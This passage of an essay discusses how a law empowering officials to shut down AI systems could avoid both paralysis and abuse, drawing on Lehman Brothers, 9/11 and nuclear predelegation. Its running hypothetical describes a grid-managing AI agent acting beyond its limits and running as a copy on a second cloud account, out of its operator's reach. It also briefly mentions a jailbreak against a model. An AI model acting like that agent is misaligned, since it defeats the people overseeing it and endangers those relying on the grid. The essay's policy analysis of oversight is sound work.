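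When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, both the safety driver and the company had contributed to the crash, but prosecutors charged only the driver. She was watching a video on her phone, and investigators thought she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching the road. But Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, had stopped putting a second employee in the car, and did too little to keep drivers alert. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

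In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue that policymakers often add a person to an automated system without deciding what that person is for. A human might be there to correct errors, to shut the system down in an emergency or to take responsibility for the result, and each role needs different conditions. They want regulators to consider the person and the machine as one system. If the grid engineer is there to stop the agent, she needs training, time and a working switch. If she has none of these, naming her in the company's procedures mainly gives investigators someone to accuse.

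This is a serious objection to some forms of standing authority, particularly a written duty for an overseer who has forty other alarms to watch. It is a weaker objection to a grant that comes with a tested switch and protection for mistakes. Even without a grant, the company could blame her for failing to call someone.

The law could hold the night-shift operator responsible only if she had information from a source other than the agent, enough time to use it, and a working control. The company would have to prove these conditions before it could discipline her for failing to stop the agent. Outsiders would claim compensation from the company, which decided how many people worked that shift. The company could recover the money from her only if she had deliberately misused the switch or deliberately ignored a danger she understood.

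## Emergency powers: paralysis without them and abuse with them

An official who can order a shutdown faces a harder choice than the grid engineer, because a mistaken order could take a model away from a whole industry. Some officials have let an emergency get worse and said afterwards that the law gave them no power to act. Others have used emergency laws for purposes the legislators never intended. Anyone drafting a shutdown law has to guard against both inaction and misuse.

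### Lehman Brothers

Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, ran short of cash in September 2008 as lenders lost confidence in it. Over a weekend, officials tried to arrange a sale to the British bank Barclays. The sale failed when Britain's financial regulator would not waive a rule requiring Barclays' shareholders to vote before the bank guaranteed Lehman's trades. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, 15 September, and the financial crisis became a worldwide panic. The next day the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance company AIG.

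Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, and other officials later said they had wanted to save Lehman but had no legal authority to do so. The law at the time let the Federal Reserve lend to almost any company in "unusual and exigent circumstances", provided the regional Reserve Bank making the loan was satisfied with the security for it. Officials said Lehman did not have enough good collateral.

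The economist Laurence Ball (2016), in *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, argues that the Federal Reserve could legally have lent to Lehman, and that doubts about the law were not why officials refused. His evidence about their motives comes from records of their discussions. Ball (2018), in *Fed Discussions of Collateral and Liquidity Support*, reports that officials discussed lending to Lehman at length before the bankruptcy but said almost nothing about its collateral or their legal authority until afterwards. In a summary of his findings, VoxEU's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, he suggests that political considerations mattered and that officials underestimated the damage the bankruptcy would do. He also finds that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson largely made the decision, and that the Federal Reserve deferred to him although it alone had the legal authority.

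The record is good evidence of what officials discussed, but they may not have discussed a limit they all took for granted. A loan's legality depends partly on what Lehman's assets were worth in the middle of a panic, and other economists disagree with Ball on this. In Money and Banking's *The Lender of Last Resort and the Lehman Bankruptcy*, friends of his doubt that Lehman was solvent, that officials could lawfully lend to an insolvent firm, and that a loan would have limited the crisis.

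On balance, a lack of legal authority looks more like an excuse for the decision not to lend than the cause of it. But officials did lack the power to take over a failing investment bank and wind it down in an orderly way, as they could with a commercial bank, and that power would have helped. Once they had ruled out a loan, only ordinary bankruptcy was left.

Congress filled that gap in 2010 with the orderly liquidation authority, part of the Dodd-Frank Act. The Federal Reserve and a second regulator, usually the agency that insures bank deposits, must each recommend a takeover by a two-thirds vote. The Treasury Secretary then decides in consultation with the President. If the company objects, the Treasury must ask a federal court in Washington to approve the takeover. The court holds a confidential hearing and has 24 hours to rule, and if it misses the deadline, the takeover goes ahead.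 The judge may refuse only if the Secretary was arbitrary in concluding that the company was a financial company in default or in danger of default.

Nobody has used this power yet, but it would be a useful model for an order to a developer that refuses to withdraw a faulty product, because several officials must agree and a judge rules within a day. That process would be too slow to stop an agent that is switching substations at two in the morning.

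The same act restricted the Federal Reserve's emergency lending. The Federal Reserve can no longer make an emergency loan to rescue one company. It has to set up a program open to a broad group of borrowers, get the Treasury Secretary's approval first, exclude insolvent firms and report to Congress within seven days. These limits caused little delay in March 2020, when the Federal Reserve announced two such programs on a single day as the pandemic spread. But they would prevent another loan like AIG's, even if officials thought it the cheapest way to stop a panic. If Congress waited for an AI disaster before writing a shutdown law, the law might similarly forbid the order needed in the next one.

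### An order that did not reach the pilots

Before 11 September 2001, American air-defence commanders understood that only the President or the Secretary of Defense could order them to shoot down an airliner. According to the official inquiry, *The 9/11 Commission Report* (2004), Vice President Dick Cheney gave that order on the day of the attacks from a shelter under the White House, between 10:10 and 10:15. He said the President had approved it in an earlier call, though the commission found no document recording that call. The last hijacked plane, United 93, had already crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03, after its passengers fought back.

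The order reached the air-defence headquarters for the north-east at 10:31. Commanders there did not pass it to the fighter pilots over Washington because they were unsure how the pilots would or should act on it. The pilots still had instructions to identify suspicious aircraft. At 10:39, Cheney told the Secretary of Defense that he understood the pilots had already shot down a couple of planes.

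Meanwhile, other fighters were taking off from Andrews air base, near the capital, at the request of the Secret Service. Their commander told them they could fire at their own discretion. Two groups of pilots were guarding the same city under different orders, and neither the President nor the Vice President knew about the Andrews group.

If commanders had already held the authority to shoot down airliners on September 11, 2001, they would have acted some minutes sooner, but probably still too late to protect the hijackers' targets. The military had nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no notice of the other three before those planes crashed. Commanders were hindered more by a lack of information than by a lack of legal authority, and when a shoot-down order finally came, it was not passed all the way down the chain of command. According to press reports later that month, the Pentagon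 authorised two Air Force generals to order a shoot-down themselves if there was no time to reach anyone more senior.

An order to shut down an AI system could also be issued but not carried out. Colgan and colleagues criticise current American proposals for focusing on who should decide and neglecting how to carry out the decision. Officials might not know which building the system is running in. Cutting the building's grid power might not stop it either, because on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The person who receives the order, perhaps a night-shift technician at a cloud company, may hesitate as the air-defence commanders did if it does not specify which machines to stop and what to do about a hospital that uses the same ones. Regular drills of the kind Britain's last-resort clause would require could expose these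 problems before an emergency.

### Eisenhower's advance authority for nuclear weapons

President Dwight Eisenhower faced the same risk of a broken chain of command, because a Soviet attack in the 1950s might have killed him or cut his communications before he could respond. He secretly authorised certain senior commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack clearly left no time for the President to decide, according to documents published in 1998 and 2001 by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. He gave the basic authority in 1957, and officials finished the detailed instructions in 1959.

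In January 1961, McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, warned the new president, John F. Kennedy, about this arrangement. He wrote that a subordinate commander facing a substantial Soviet military action could start a nuclear war on his own initiative if a communications failure at either end kept him from reaching the President. Daniel Ellsberg, who studied nuclear command in the Pacific as a government consultant, writes in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the American commander there had passed similar authority further down. He adds that atmospheric conditions cut the commander's headquarters off from Washington for part of most days.

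Later presidents narrowed the arrangement. In 1962 Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons stationed with allied forces in Europe, so that no one holding a weapon could use it without the code. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers told him that if he was dead or out of reach, the standing instructions called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if only one of them had attacked. He approved changes that allowed a more limited response and no longer permitted a nuclear response to a conventional attack.

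Someone can usually restart an AI model after a mistaken shutdown, so giving authority in advance is much safer for AI than it was for nuclear weapons. But some of Eisenhower's terms would be dangerous in any field. Losing contact with a superior was part of what activated the authority, although contact can fail for harmless reasons. The instructions also stayed secret for about four decades, so almost nobody outside the government could point out their faults.

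A shutdown law could avoid both paralysis and abuse. It could publicly name who holds the power when a minister can't be reached, and forbid those people to pass it on. It might let a deputy acting alone block one function of a model for a day, but not close a data centre. For the broadest measures, the law could copy Kennedy's locks on nuclear weapons by requiring a code that a second person holds.

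### Limits on American presidents

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the government to take over most of the country's steel mills a few hours before a planned strike. The companies sued. On 2 June, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, the Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that Truman had no authority to do so. This was very fast for the Court, but the takeover still lasted almost eight weeks.

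Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion became the usual test for such cases. Under it, a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman's case was weak partly because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize factories and decided against it.

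Congress has mostly been silent about stopping AI systems inside the United States. Senator Paul's objection in September was not a decision by Congress, because it was only one senator's refusal to skip the normal procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act would give an order against a covered company the strongest legal basis under Jackson's test, but it might weaken an order against a company that Congress had deliberately left out.

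The National Emergencies Act of 1976 governs how presidents declare emergencies, but does not define an emergency. The President must publish the declaration and name the laws he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress could originally end one by its own vote, but a Supreme Court decision in 1983 made such votes invalid, and Congress now needs either the President's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses. When it voted in 2019 to end Donald Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, he vetoed the resolution. An expiry date is also a weak limit if the person who uses the power can extend it, and presidents have kept renewing the emergency over Iran that Jimmy Carter declared in 1979.

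Presidents most often combine such a declaration with the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, and lets the President block transactions involving foreign property interests. It would be hard to use against an American company's grid agent that had gone wrong on its own, and easier if a foreign government had taken over the agent. IEEPA also bars the President from regulating personal communications or the exchange of informational materials. Federal judges relied on these exceptions in 2020 to block the Trump administration's restrictions on the video app TikTok, and a chatbot developer could make a similar argument.

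On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, by six votes to three, that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on the President's power to "regulate" imports, but the majority held that this word does not include a power to tax. An order to stop a foreign AI service would be closer to the text, which expressly allows the President to "prevent or prohibit" transactions. But officials can no longer be confident that courts will find a large new power in an old law's general wording.

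The law closest to a shutdown switch is section 606 of title 47 of the US Code, part of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the President close radio stations in any national emergency he proclaims. He may close or take control of facilities for wire communication only if he proclaims a war or a threat of war. This second power ends no later than six months after the war or threat ends, and the government must pay fair compensation for any facility it uses or controls.

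It is unclear whether a court would treat a data centre as a wire facility. Closing network facilities would also cut off far more than one agent, and a faulty scheduler at an American electricity company is not a threat of war. Presidents therefore have very broad powers over foreign property and communications in wartime, but little that would clearly let them order a narrow measure against a single domestic AI system. This gap gives officials a reason to stretch existing laws to cover such cases.

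### The arguments in *Lawfare*

Legislators are proposing a kill switch, but Lisa Klaassen and Frazier complain that nobody has settled its terms. They also report that after the summer's incidents, six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI will someday destroy humanity, and half wanted development to pause.

Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* warns that this fear could make it normal for officials to invoke emergency powers before an emergency exists. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, and then let the governor suspend regulations, restrict movement and take private property. States discovered the problem late in the COVID-19 pandemic. Michigan's Supreme Court struck down a 1945 law that let the governor extend an emergency indefinitely, and Pennsylvania's voters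 limited declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them.

The article proposes an objective trigger that public anxiety or a developer's own warning would not meet without independent scrutiny. This is sensible for a declaration that gives a governor sweeping powers, but too strict for a narrow order to stop an AI system. A developer seldom has much to gain from exaggerating a fault in its own product, and checking the warning might take too long to prevent the harm.

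Who decides, and on what legal basis, is the subject of Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, an analysis of the June directive against Anthropic. He considers the government's authority plausible, but says that it depends on what exactly the directive controlled:

- *Model weights* fit export law best. But users of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, perhaps including people needed to repair the model.
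- *Dangerous outputs* might count as controlled technology if they contain information necessary to develop something like software for cyberattacks.
- *All foreign access* is the hardest to justify, because export controls have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software remotely. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that members doubted existing law went so far.

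An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog is more sceptical, noting that the Commerce Department's letter required a licence for the two models themselves but didn't mention individual outputs or the controlled items they might help someone build. A company would also have trouble getting a court to settle the question, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions under it from the usual law on challenging federal agencies. That leaves mainly constitutional claims and the argument that officials went beyond the statute.

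Rozenshtein's account shows how hard it is to rule out a political motive. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak serious enough to make a cyberweapon work. He said the administration then asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic called the flaw narrow. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the directive as vindication of the Pentagon's earlier decision to cut ties with Anthropic.

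In that earlier dispute, the government had tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". An opinion article in Reason (2026) calls this bullying and describes it as retaliation for Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology however it wanted. Anthropic sued, partly on free-speech grounds. A contributor to TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* says that a federal judge found the government's action was probably unlawful retaliation.

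None of this proves the June directive was also retaliation. If Sacks was right about the jailbreak, officials had a serious reason to act. But the directive set out no standard for testing that reason. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set meaningful standards and a defined process. He notes that days before the directive, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar, including an independent assessment of the model and protection against political favouritism.

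### Speech, and services that depend on the model

A shutdown can also interrupt lawful speech. In *Why the First Amendment Protects AI*, Barthold (2026) argues that most current proposals restrict AI output because of its content and would fail strict scrutiny. Under that test, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. His examples are bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI systems.

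The argument has little force against an order to stop an agent that is breaking into computers, because that is conduct rather than speech, but it has more against an order to withdraw a chatbot because it might explain how to break into one. Courts have not settled how far the First Amendment protects AI output. In January 2025, however, the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, because the government's concern about the collection of Americans' data was a good enough reason and was unrelated to content. A shutdown law would therefore be safer in court if its triggers were based on what a system does to computers, power lines or bodies, and not on the opinions it expresses.

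CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, says that the June directive came without warning or a transition period and hurt people who were using the models to defend computer systems. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argues that the shutdown did not improve safety. That claim is hard to check because nobody knows how many attacks the withdrawal prevented, or how many weaknesses defenders failed to find without the models.

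A broad order may also miss some of the AI it is meant to stop. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI is now in phones, laptops, networks and data centres, and that someone would have to find all of it before shutting it down. Perez expects failures in such tightly connected systems to be normal, and wants operators to keep fallbacks that do not rely on AI. A ministry that knew which hospitals and electricity companies had a working fallback could order a shutdown with much less hesitation.

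### Safeguards and their cost in speed

Each of these dangers has a safeguard, and most of the safeguards don't have to delay the first order. The time limits below are suggestions for a shutdown power, and legislators could reasonably choose others.

| Danger | Safeguard | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|
| An emergency that never ends | The order expires after seven days unless a judge extends it | None at first, but staff must prepare for court while still handling the emergency |
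| A pretext, or favour to a rival | Written reasons that identify the evidence and explain why similar models may keep running | Perhaps half an hour, or almost none if the official may give them orally and write them down within a day |
| An unlawful or mistaken order | A court ruling within 72 hours, with the order in force until then | None before the order |
| Misuse that nobody hears about | A report to legislators within seven days, and a public version later | None before the order |
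| Harm to lawful speech and dependent services | The narrowest measure likely to work | Time to find out who uses the system, and a second order if the first measure fails |
| One official's bad judgement or motive | The agreement of a second, independent official | The time needed to reach that person and explain the evidence |

American surveillance law already combines immediate action with early court review. In an emergency, the Attorney General may authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent without a court order, but must inform a judge at the time and apply for an order within seven days. An AI shutdown law could use a shorter period, since a company may lose its customers within a week. It should also require the government to start the court case. The Supreme Court required this of film censors in 1965, reasoning that exhibitors might otherwise accept a censor's decision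 without challenging it. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the company would have to start the case.

Fast review also has drawbacks. A judge with three days to study a new model will probably accept much of what the government's experts say, especially if the evidence is secret. The company's engineers may have to write statements for the court when they should be repairing the fault. An independent expert on call to the court would help the judge but would not free the engineers to work on the repair.

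An official can issue a narrow order quickly only if the company has prepared for it. If a developer keeps a current list of its hospital and electricity customers, the official can exempt them in a sentence. Otherwise the official must choose between a broad order now and a narrow one in several hours. The grid example is simpler, because the official could order the second cloud company to suspend the single account running the copied agent.

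Requiring a second official to approve an order is the only safeguard here that necessarily delays a first order. Suppose the ministry has a 95 percent chance of reaching any given official within ten minutes on a given night, independently of the others. It could reach both officials on about 90 percent of nights and would have to wait on the rest. If each official had a deputy who was equally easy to reach, it could fill both roles on 99.5 percent of nights. For the remaining nights, the law could let one official order a narrow stop that lasts 24 hours.

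Requiring a second official to approve a stop is worth the delay only if that official is independent. If one official would wrongly order a stop in 10 percent of doubtful cases, and a second would approve a fifth of those mistakes, the rate of wrongful stops falls to 2 percent. If the second official always agrees with the first, it stays at 10 percent.

In the United States, the obvious source of a second opinion is the federal centre that tests AI models, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The centre has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its research and receives $10 million a year. It could still supply evidence, but its agreement would be a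 poor check on a president who wanted to punish a developer. A duty judge would be harder to pressure, but someone would have to explain the model to the judge at short notice, possibly at night.

Broadband Breakfast reports that Representative Lieu still wants Congress to pass his bill before it lapses in January, when he joins the leadership of a House with a Democratic majority. If the bill lapses, its sponsors could give the next version an expiry date for orders and put the burden of going to court on the government, and neither change would slow the first order.
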